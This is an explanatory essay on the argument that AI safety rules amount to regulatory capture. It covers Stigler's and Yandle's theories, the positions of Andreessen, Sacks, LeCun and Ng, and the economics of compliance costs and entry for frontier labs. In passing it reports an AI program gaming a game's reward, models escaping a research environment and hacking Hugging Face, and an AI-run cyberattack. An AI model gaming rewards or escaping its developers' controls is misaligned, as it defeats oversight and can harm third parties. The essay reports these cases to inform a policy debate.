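# Regulatory capture as the accelerationist objection to AI safety rules

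## What is regulatory capture, and who are the Baptists and the bootleggers?

Many people who want rapid AI progress object that safety rules for the most advanced systems would mainly protect the largest AI companies from competition. They add that sincere safety campaigners unintentionally give those companies moral cover for laws that make them money.

The objection draws on two ideas from the economics of regulation that long predate today's AI industry. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence produces a policy that serves the industry, or part of it, against the public interest. In a "Baptists and bootleggers" coalition, one group wants a rule on moral grounds and another profits from it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to AI in 2023.

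Here, an accelerationist is someone who wants companies to develop AI quickly and thinks most proposed safety rules would do more harm than good. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Accelerationists can raise the regulatory capture objection without doubting that the advocates of safety rules are honest. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, says many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" and calls it unfair to accuse them of setting out to capture regulators, but it worries about how companies can use that sincerity.

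### Why an industry might want to be regulated

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the University of Chicago economist George Stigler attacked the common view that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Most people now associate the idea of regulatory capture with Stigler, though the phrase does not appear in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*.

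Stigler used the oil import quotas of the time to explain why a company would want rules instead of money. The quotas cost American consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been just as attractive to the industry, but existing refiners would have had to share it with every new refiner it drew into the business. A rule that keeps newcomers out avoids this problem, so Stigler proposed that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. He gave the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, the federal agency that decided which airlines could fly, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

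That explains the motive, but not how an industry gets its way in a democracy, where consumers have far more votes. According to ProMarket (2021), Stigler borrowed his answer from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that a compact group of producers will organise more successfully than a scattered public. In an invented example, a rule costs each of 100 million households $10 a year and passes $800 million of that to four companies. A household that studied the rule, found allies and fought it would save at most $10 a year. Each company stands to lose $200 million a year, so each will hire lobbyists, and four companies can easily agree on how to split the lobbying bill. Politicians face the same imbalance. Stigler wrote that if a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, those industries will work to elect someone more obliging, while most of the voters the legislator protected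 will never hear of it.

His best example comes from the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. It is hard to think of a road safety reason for that difference.

Stigler's broader statistical evidence was weaker. He tested whether American states had licensed eleven occupations, from barbers to physicians, earlier where the occupation was larger and more concentrated in cities. Over half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". He also observed that politics gives small firms more weight than the market does, which fits poorly with how accelerationists use his work. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to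 11.4 percent of their daily oil use, and the largest only 3.8 percent. Stigler's theory therefore predicts that firms already in an industry will seek protection from newcomers, but not that the biggest of them will collect most of the benefit.

### Sunday closing laws

Stigler explained why a company might want a rule but said less about how anyone could defend such a rule in public. Bruce Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition and consumer-protection agency. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed federal regulations for a White House council, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that many of them already knew it, and that the industries concerned did not always oppose the expensive rules. Some industries feared that the economists would succeed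 in removing the rules.

His example was the Sunday closing law, which shut bars and liquor stores. Baptists lobbied for such laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. The regulators were content too, since a blanket closing rule is easy to administer.

Yandle returned to the idea in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), where he described what each side contributes. The Baptists supply a public argument that a politician can repeat without embarrassment, and the bootleggers supply money from the profits they expect the law to bring. In his view, neither is enough alone. The Baptists also keep watching for violations after the law passes, which gives the bootleggers free policing.

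The Baptists' sincerity helps the bootleggers. A legislator who votes to close rival liquor sellers as a favour to a donor risks a scandal, but if a church asks for the same vote, the legislator appears to be acting on conscience. A campaigner who believes in the cause is also likely to persuade more people than a hired one, and will keep campaigning after the funding ends.

The two groups agree only up to a point, however, and can differ over the details of a rule. Bootleggers, Yandle wrote, "want to limit competition, not intake". They would back a ban on Sunday sales but never a ban on Sunday drinking, which Baptists might well prefer. He saw the same pattern in the federal Clean Air Act of 1977, which required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers even if it burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty eastern coal,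 because the rule took away much of the advantage of cleaner western coal.

The two sides don't have to meet for the theory to apply. In 2021 the economist Jeremy Horpedahl described a nearly literal case for the Cato Institute, from Arkansas, where counties decide by local vote whether to allow alcohol sales. The underlying study, *Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots*, uses the spending reports that campaign committees must file. In 2008, residents of Sharp County, where sales were illegal, petitioned for a vote on legalising them. One opposing committee raised over $18,000, nearly all of it from churches. Another raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors across the Missouri border. Each committee sued separately to challenge the signatures on the petition. The church group was unhappy when the courts merged the two suits, and one member told a newspaper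 that the group would never have considered taking alcohol money. The petition failed. Four years later the liquor stores stayed out, the churches raised about $11,000 and spent none of it on lawyers, and the county legalised sales.

Horpedahl found the pattern elsewhere in the state. Liquor stores had paid for a large campaign in only one of eleven counties that legalised sales after 2006. That fits Yandle's theory, though liquor stores may also avoid campaigns they expect to lose, in which case their money matters less than it appears to.

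Popular retellings often bring in Prohibition, the nationwide ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. The Independent Institute, for instance, describes Yandle as drawing on both Sunday laws and Prohibition, but his 1983 example concerned only Sunday sales. A Sunday law gives bootleggers a modest advantage while legal sellers stay open the other six days, whereas Prohibition abolished the legal trade altogether. Readers who picture Prohibition will therefore imagine a much more drastic rule than the theory requires.

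The comparison between bootleggers and AI labs is imperfect. A bootlegger already sells outside the law, so a rule that closes bars costs him nothing. A frontier lab would have to obey a safety rule, and it comes out ahead only if the rule costs its rivals more than it costs the lab. The bootlegger's profit from closing bars on Sunday also doesn't show that the Baptist is wrong about the harm of Sunday drinking.

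### What counts as capture

Stigler and Yandle described how private interests can shape rules, but judging whether that has happened in a given case requires a definition. The most useful one for AI comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This influence covers much more than lobbying, and the paper lists fifteen channels, including political donations, hiring former officials and funding academics whose work policymakers read.

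A rule must meet both parts of Wei and colleagues' definition to count as capture. A rule that serves the public is not capture, even if a company benefits from it and lobbied hard for it. Nor is a harmful rule that no company influenced, even if some company profits from it. The requirement of influence separates this definition from looser talk of Baptists and bootleggers. The R Street Institute argues that a coalition of advocates and industry produces the same result as direct lobbying by the industry. That may be true for a small competitor, but under the definition it is capture only if some company actually exerted influence.

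Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, require stronger evidence: that the industry knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, and did so effectively enough to account for a good part of the change. Very few accusations meet this standard. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board, which Stigler also cited, the closest American case, but even there they find proof of the airlines' part in it "elusive". They accept that such a strict test will miss some real capture, and prefer that to finding capture where there is none, an error they think is far more common.

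The harder problem is deciding what counts as the "public interest". Someone who thinks frontier models pose little danger will see a costly safety rule as a burden with no benefit. Someone who expects those models to cause catastrophes may think the same rule is worth having even if it gives a few labs a larger share of the market. They can agree on who lobbied whom and still disagree about whether the rule is captured. Anyone who calls a safety rule captured is therefore also judging how much good it would do, and needs to defend that judgement separately.

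### Rules that shut rivals out and rules that bind nobody

Wei and colleagues observe that most people who warn of regulatory capture in AI have only Stigler's version in mind. Carpenter and Moss call this entry-barrier capture, in which established firms obtain rules that keep competitors out. North Carolina's dental board is a small and rather clear example. By law, practising dentists held six of its eight seats, according to the Federal Trade Commission's opinion by Commissioner Rosch in *In the Matter of The North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*. When non-dentists began whitening teeth for much less money, dentists complained, and the board sent at least 47 cease-and-desist letters, Courthouse News reported. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board.

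Companies can also use their influence to get rules weakened, delayed or left unenforced, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. The Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people, is a likely instance. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) says that career officials at the Federal Aviation Administration, which had certified the aircraft, documented cases in which managers overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's behest. The majority party's staff wrote the underlying report, so it is not neutral, but it draws on an estimated 600,000 pages of documents and interviews with dozens of current and former employees of Boeing and the agency.

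Corrosive capture can also work through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Carpenter and Moss point to two federal banking agencies that, in the 1990s and early 2000s, stopped states from applying their own mortgage laws to federally chartered lenders.

In the *Conclusion* to the same volume, Moss and Carpenter think that industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably the more common kind. Agencies that govern a single industry, and can hand out protection within it, have become rarer, while health, safety and environmental rules that most firms want loosened have multiplied. Their judgement is informed by case studies rather than a count of cases.

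Because there are two kinds of capture, almost any position a company takes can be made to look like capture. If a frontier lab supports a safety bill, critics can accuse it of building a barrier against smaller rivals, and if it opposes the bill, other critics can accuse it of trying to escape control. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that every regulation moves money from someone to someone else, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed". To judge an accusation of capture, one has to look at what the particular rule would do to the lab and its rivals, and at what the lab did to bring the rule about.

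## How does the accelerationist argument run, and who makes it?

Marc Andreessen set out the best-known version of the argument in *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023. He co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups. The essay responded to a wave of public warnings about AI, which he regarded as a moral panic. He used Yandle's two groups to explain who was behind the panic.

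Andreessen sets the original story in Prohibition rather than Sunday closing. He says the Baptists of AI sincerely believe the technology could cause a catastrophe ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government put up barriers against startups and against open-source software, which anyone may copy and change. He fears the result will be a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors".

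Andreessen's central claim is that the bootleggers, the executives, win. He thinks they are cynical and the Baptists, the campaigners, are naive, so the bootleggers get the law they want and the Baptists wonder what went wrong. His only modern example is the Dodd-Frank banking law of 2010, which is thin support for a claim about how such movements often end. But he also says the bootleggers use the Baptists as cover even when the Baptists are right, so pointing out that AI is dangerous is not enough to answer him.

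Andreessen then extends the charge to people who work on AI safety for a living. He first attributes it to "a cynic" but later asserts it himself, saying safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". In notes on the essay, the writer Alan Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen offers as evidence of paid attacks on AI. It led to a Stanford project whose findings included many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern.

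The charge also changes the meaning of "bootlegger". By Andreessen's own definition, a bootlegger profits because a rule keeps competitors out, but a university researcher has no such competitors. At most, the researcher gains from public worry about AI, even if no law results, and one could say something similar about an investor who gains from public enthusiasm.

Andreessen concedes that it isn't enough to identify the actors and impugn their motives, and that readers should also consider the arguments on their merits. He then discusses five supposed risks and accepts only one, that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments will misuse AI. He thinks existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI can deal with that. He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill everyone a "category error", because AI is not alive and has no goals.

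### The argument in five steps

Other accelerationists have since filled in parts that Andreessen only sketched. In its strongest form, the argument runs like this:

1. Safety rules cost small firms more, in proportion to their size, than they cost large ones.
2. The largest labs know this and use their influence to shape the rules.
3. Sincere safety advocates supply the political support.
4. The rules that result entrench the largest labs and add little safety.
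5. Therefore, people should oppose the rules.

The first four statements are empirical, so evidence about a particular rule could show whether each is true. The fifth is a judgement about what to do.

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, argues in the podcast interview *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (Frazier, Perault and Patja, 2025) that compliance is harder for startups than for large companies. At Meta, where he used to work, he saw the policy team grow from a dozen or so people to several hundred. Some of the companies he now works with have no policy team and no general counsel. An audit that Meta could hand to existing staff would take people at a startup away from building the product. Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, argues more bluntly in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that Anthropic has the resources to understand and obey a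 complex compliance regime and a ten-person startup does not. This argument is plausible for a rule that covers both companies but does not hold for one that exempts the startup, so one has to check it law by law.

The claim that the labs knowingly shape the rules to their advantage is harder to establish, because it depends on what executives know and intend. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had converged in calling for regulation, and that their companies already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process. But it also described the people lobbying hardest for regulation as those with the most to lose from an AI slowdown, which gives them a reason to oppose strict rules even if they would benefit from rules that keep competitors out.

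The political support that safety advocates lend is easier to observe, since they campaign in public. A lab may not need them, though, because a single speaker can fill both roles. In Reason, Yandle applied his theory to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's call for regulation and found the "Baptist" element in Altman's own moral appeal.

The fourth statement combines two claims that need not both be true, because a rule could entrench the largest labs and also make AI much safer. Perault rejects that possibility for rules on how companies develop models, which he calls "a tax on math". He argues that these rules slow innovation and do little to protect consumers, though he allows that the public might get some safety because companies build less.

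Suppose, though, that all four statements are true of some rule. Does it follow that people should oppose it? If the rule added no safety whatever, it would, since the rule would have costs and no benefits. But the usual claim is that such rules add *little* safety, and a little protection against an enormous harm can be worth a lot. Roughly, a rule is worth having when

*reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm > cost of the rule*

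where the cost includes whatever the public loses from weaker competition.

Suppose a rule entrenches the leading labs, costs the public $20 billion a year and lowers the yearly chance of an AI disaster by one in a thousand. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of damage, the rule prevents an expected $1 billion of damage a year and is a bad bargain. It becomes a very good one if the disaster would do $100 trillion of damage, because it then prevents an expected $100 billion a year. The labs' lobbying and profits are the same in both cases. So to get from the fourth statement to the fifth, an accelerationist also has to claim that the risk is small enough for the costs to outweigh the added safety.

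Andreessen calls the idea of extinction by AI a category error. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, many officials in the second Trump administration started out with a similar view and thought fears about AI's capabilities were dramatically overstated.

Andreessen's reason for the claim is weak, because software doesn't have to be alive to pursue the wrong objective. Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, recalls an example from OpenAI in 2016. Researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game, and instead of finishing the race it circled one spot, crashing and catching fire, because it could collect points there forever. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, reports a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and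 hacked the AI company Hugging Face. These episodes show that being a machine doesn't guarantee that a system will stay within the limits its makers set, though neither shows that AI could kill everyone.

### Startups and "Little Tech"

People who accuse the labs of capture differ over whom they want to protect, and they don't all conclude that governments should leave AI alone. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) of a16z want to protect startups. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, they called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promised to support politicians of either party who help them. They argued that successful companies "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by seeking laws that newcomers cannot cope with.

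They apply this to every industry, with AI as one example among several. In their account, big companies want protection and have the political connections to get it. Safety campaigners play no part, which makes the account closer to Stigler's theory than to Yandle's. The agenda is therefore simpler than Andreessen's essay of the year before, but it doesn't discuss whether the campaigners have a point.

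The firm fought California's safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, but it does not oppose all regulation. Perault wants governments to police harmful uses of AI, not the development of models. He points out that laws on consumer protection, civil rights and competition contain no exception for AI. He accepts that states might need some new laws of this kind, but wants the federal government to set the rules for the national market. He also likes Utah's approach, in which the state reviews its existing law before writing more and lets companies try out products under relaxed rules.

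This works well enough when the danger comes from a customer, such as a lender who uses AI to discriminate, but less well when it arises inside a lab. The models that hacked Hugging Face did so from the developer's own research environment, and a law about harmful use would have applied only after the break-in.

Critics have turned the accusation of self-interest back on a16z. An article in Tech Policy Press argued that the firm is fighting consumer protection because enforcement might hurt its investments. Andreessen said in July 2023 that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", but Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, noted that he sat on the board of Meta. An a16z spokesperson declined to say which big companies he meant. A financial stake doesn't prove that a16z is wrong about competition, any more than it proves that the labs are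 wrong about safety.

### Open models

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, two prominent AI researchers, worry most about how safety rules would affect open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In October 2023 LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry". He was replying to researchers who had warned of catastrophe, and told them they were giving ammunition to people lobbying for a ban on open research, according to DailyAI.

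LeCun feared political harm as much as economic harm. If regulation wiped out open models, he argued, a few companies in China and on the American West Coast would control most of what people read and see, which would gravely harm democracy and cultural diversity. He still wanted governments to regulate AI products. He had called the doomsday scenarios "preposterous", so he too relied on a low estimate of the risk. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* noted that Meta had a commercial interest in open models, but reasoned that a scientist of his standing could work anywhere and was probably speaking his mind.

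LeCun repeated the charge after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. A US senator responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, LeCun thought companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to frighten legislators into shutting out open competitors.

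Ng, who once taught Altman at Stanford, made much the same accusation in October 2023. Business Insider quoted him as saying that some large technology companies were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" because they would rather not compete with open source. A few weeks later, *Keep Open Source Free!* (Ng, 2023) distinguished regulating a technology from regulating its applications. Ng would regulate a medical device that uses an AI model, for example, but not the training of the model. He also wrote that some people in Washington wanted to restrict open models to keep them from America's adversaries, a motive unrelated to profit.

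In June 2026 the US government temporarily restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for all users worldwide. Ng blamed Anthropic for public alarm, and in this case that alarm may have hurt the company. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng (2026) argued that a company that markets its products through fear makes government control more likely. If Anthropic had been spreading fear to gain protection, the strategy was risky, because the company could not choose what a frightened government would do.

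The companies also do not divide as neatly as LeCun's post suggested. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models had 235 corporate signatories. Microsoft organised it, Amazon and Nvidia signed, and OpenAI added its name later. Their support makes it hard to describe open models as the cause of small firms against giants.

### David Sacks and Anthropic

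In October 2025 the accusation came from the White House. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published a speech he gave in Berkeley as an essay. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature", expected it to advance much further and described himself as "deeply afraid". The next day David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

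Sacks's charge is harsher than Andreessen's. Andreessen described the frightened people as honest and mostly separate from those who profit. Sacks attributed both roles to a single company and suggested that it used fear as a business tool.

Clark's essay gives that reading only limited support. He asked the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, monitor their products for harm to mental health and children, and publish what they know about systems that behave in ways nobody intended. These disclosure demands would also apply to Anthropic, and he did not ask for licences. His remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things" could raise suspicion, though a public speech would be an odd place to hide a lobbying strategy. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing"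 and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

Others soon joined in, several with stakes of their own. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, whose investment firm had put money into Anthropic, called it "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who ran a rival lab, endorsed Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked the campaigners, accusing an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to make law for the whole country.

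A week after the original post, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), which made three points that bear on capture. First, SB 53, the California law Anthropic had backed, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Second, harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers. Third, Anthropic would rather have one federal standard than a patchwork of state laws, though it had opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws that offered no federal rules in their place.

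The exemption is his best point. Anthropic's revenue was then about $7 billion a year, so the law would bind Anthropic and exempt a small rival, the reverse of what the argument about compliance costs predicts. Nolan adds that no other major lab backed SB 53, which would be surprising if the bill favored the largest labs.

The point about customers is much weaker. Startups that build apps on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, pay Anthropic, but startups that train competing models take business away from it, so the company could welcome many of the first kind and still want none of the second. The exemption also doesn't settle Sacks's complaint about the states in general, since other states might pass laws without one. Sacks repeated the accusation in August 2026, after leaving his White House post, in a public argument that involved Amodei and the investor Gavin Baker.

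### Suspicious of the labs, but for different reasons

In September 2026 one of Anthropic's investors made the charge. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data company Palantir and runs the investment firm 8VC, said that what OpenAI and Anthropic were pushing was "very dangerous" and could leave an oligopoly in control of AI policy. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) describes his complaint as mainly about people close to the two companies funding outside groups to campaign for stricter rules. This worry is about who writes the law, and it could apply even to a law that costs startups nothing.

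Lonsdale's view is interesting because he owns shares in Anthropic, and a rule that protected the company from competition ought to make them more valuable. He also backs other technology companies, so his interests are mixed. His conclusion was milder than his language. He said that "safety is a real thing", urged care in responding to it and remained proud of his investment.

Some critics of corporate power distrust the labs as much as accelerationists do but want more regulation. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that AI needed no regulation, but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He can accept that labs try to write rules for their own benefit and still reject the accelerationist conclusion, because he sees their influence as a reason for the government to write better rules without them.

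Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, goes further and disputes the labs' motives. She noticed that whenever OpenAI called for regulation, it limited the request to artificial general intelligence or models above some threshold, which would exempt everything the company was already selling. In her view, technology companies know that some regulation is coming and support narrow measures to head off bolder ones. That would be closer to corrosive capture than to the barrier against newcomers that Andreessen expects. West's institute responded with a framework for public rules that do not depend on trusting the companies.

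## How could a safety rule protect a large lab from competitors?

A frontier lab has to obey a safety rule just as its rivals do, so it gains only if the rule hurts them enough to make up for its own costs. Accelerationists point out that large companies can afford lawyers and small ones can't, but that alone doesn't show that the lab gains overall.

### Raising rivals' costs

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains when a firm can gain by raising its competitors' costs. It compares this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up, and may never recover the money. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit straight away, even if the rivals stay in business, because firms with higher costs sell less. The paper lists government regulation among the possible methods and notes that a mandatory product standard could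 shut rivals out at almost no cost to the leading firm.

Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. When the rivals' costs rise, they supply less, so the dominant firm can sell the same quantity as before at a higher price. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. In an invented example, a lab charges $10 a unit for a service that costs it $7. A rule adds $1 to the lab's average cost and $4 to what its rivals pay for each extra unit they supply. If the rivals cut back enough for the lab to charge $12, its margin grows from $3 to $4 a unit. But if customers would rather stop buying than pay more, the lab can't raise its price and its margin falls to $2.

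Many safety duties don't fit this model well. A yearly safety report costs about the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a million. It is a fixed compliance cost, meaning a cost of obeying a rule that doesn't grow with the firm's size, and it gives a rival that stays in business no reason to sell less. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a firm can still gain from such a cost if it keeps at least one rival out of the market, even when the firm pays as much as its rivals or more.

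Suppose, again with invented figures, that two labs each earn $3 billion a year before fixed costs of $1 billion, and that either would earn $8 billion if it had the market to itself. A new rule adds $2.5 billion to each lab's fixed costs. Both labs lose money if they both stay, but if one leaves, the other makes $4.5 billion a year, more than double its old profit of $2 billion.

For the rule to protect the lab that lobbied for it, that lab must stay in the market while its rival leaves. Hviid and Olczak argue that it will stay, because no lab would push for a ruinous rule while planning to quit, and its rivals can work that out. This argument relies heavily on the rivals' reasoning. The rule also has to be expensive. If it added only $1 billion to each lab's costs, both would stay and their profits would halve. A lab that lobbies for a cheap rule is therefore unlikely to drive out a rival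 of its own size, though it might still deter a much weaker one.

### The cost of getting in

A new company will enter the market if

*expected profit > cost of building a competitive model + compliance cost + cost of delay*

with everything counted over the same period. A safety rule can raise the compliance cost or the cost of delay, and it can lower expected profit by making success less certain.

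Accelerationists talk most about compliance costs, which they say fall hardest on small firms. In a hypothetical example, a rule costs every company $5 million a year. That would take 25 percent of revenue from a firm that earns $20 million, which might well close, but only 0.05 percent from one that earns $10 billion.

A size threshold, below which a rule does not apply, changes this. If the rule exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, the small firm pays nothing and the large one still pays $5 million. New York chose that threshold for the amended version of its law on frontier developers, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). A company that grows just past the threshold would pay 1 percent of its revenue, which is a nuisance but hardly a barrier to competing.

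Suppose a company that wants to compete with the frontier labs must spend $1 billion on training before it can sell anything. A year of compliance, at $5 million, adds half a percent to that cost. This changes investors' decision only if they expect the model to earn between $1 billion and $1.005 billion. They would fund a model they expected to earn $1.2 billion, and reject one they expected to earn $900 million, with or without the rule.

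Real compliance costs may be smaller still. A writer for the think tank AEI, who thinks advocates of safety laws play down the burden, asked leading language models to estimate how much work New York's bill would create for a frontier company. The estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. At an assumed $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, about 0.1 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold. Language models are a shaky source for such figures, and these estimates were based on an earlier version of the law, but the highest one would have to be more than forty times too low for compliance to cost 5 percent of that company's revenue.

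Large labs also have the advantage of spreading compliance work over several products. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to meeting the requirements of the EU's AI Act. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker explains that a company that can show its largest model is safe will have very little left to do for smaller models with similar safeguards. A newcomer with only one model has to recover the whole cost of compliance from that model.

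Heavier rules would matter more. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which proposes an elaborate system of oversight, concedes that high compliance costs could entrench the leading labs because nobody else could afford to comply. But the cost of training keeps most companies out even without regulation. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) points out that training a model costs far more than answering each additional question with it, so a company with many users can spread the training cost across them. Those users also generate data that help the company train its next model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can train a frontier model, and only once or twice a year. A small number of competitors is therefore poor evidence of capture, since the market would probably have few competitors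 without regulation.

### Waiting for approval

Delay can hurt a new frontier lab much more than paperwork does. A licensing rule forbids an activity until a government body permits it, so a company may have to wait before it trains or releases a model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a check before training, under which only developers who submit to oversight could train potentially risky systems.

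If a regulator holds up the release for six months after the entrant has spent its $1 billion, and its investors want a return of 15 percent a year, the delay costs about $75 million, fifteen times the yearly compliance bill in the earlier example. The model also becomes less competitive as better ones come out. A delay before training costs less because the company hasn't yet paid for the computation, but it still has to pay its researchers. An incumbent, a firm already established in the market, can keep selling its current model while it waits for permission to release the next one.

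Delay can also hurt the incumbent. If the rule covers only models more capable than any yet released, the leading lab will usually reach that level first and have to wait, and its competitors can use the time to catch up. A lab that wanted protection would benefit more from a rule that made every newcomer wait, however weak its model.

### Officials and standards

Approval takes longer and is harder to predict when the law leaves a lot to an official's judgement. The third draft of the EU's Code often did this. Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to "mitigate the risks"* counted 107 uses of "appropriate" in the draft's safety and security section and asked who would decide what the word meant. A large lab can send specialists to explain why its methods are appropriate. A small company may have to guess, and pay for extra tests in case it has guessed wrong.

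*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons to expect capture in this industry: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three make officials depend on the leading labs for advice. But officials with discretion reward companies in political favour, which aren't always the largest. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* warns that a powerful regulator could retaliate against labs that fall out of favour. In June 2026, the government imposed restrictions on Anthropic despite its size.

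Regulators can avoid some of this vagueness by writing down what good companies already do, which may also suit the incumbents because they then have little to change. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the same draft of the Code with public documents from more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the safety and security measures, at least five companies' documents contained relevant passages. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also notes that the safety framework each company must write resembles the policies labs had already published. A company that follows the Code also gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume it is obeying the law.

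This looks like Salop and Scheffman's product standard, which costs the leader almost nothing, but it's weak evidence of capture. A regulator that didn't want to favor anyone would also start from existing practice to learn what works. Stelling and colleagues were looking for precedents and did not test whether any company complied. A newcomer can also copy the incumbents' published policies, which is cheaper than inventing its own. Copying is harder when the standard requires a large security team or a particular training method.

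### Models that nobody can recall

Once a company has released a model's weights, it can't switch off the copies, watch how people use them or make anyone install a correction, however much it spends. A rule that requires any of these things therefore makes the compliance cost in the entry condition effectively infinite for open-weight developers.

From August 2026, the European Commission's enforcement powers include model recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A lab that runs its model only on its own servers can comply with a recall within hours. Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen family of open-weight models, could take down its own copies, but it could not recall the models that other people have built from Qwen and published. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more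 than 150,000 such models.

Other duties are manageable for open-weight developers. According to METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, California's SB 53 requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. An open-weight developer can assess its internal use as well as any other developer. It will hear about fewer incidents, because they happen on other people's computers, but it can report those it learns of.

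Even a company as large as Alibaba would have as much trouble recalling an open model as a university laboratory would, so exempting small companies only partly answers LeCun's and Ng's complaint. Closed labs would gain because they would face less cheap competition. But open models can't be recalled, which is also why a dangerous one would be so hard to deal with, so whether the duty is justified again depends on how dangerous such models are.

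### Uncertainty about the law

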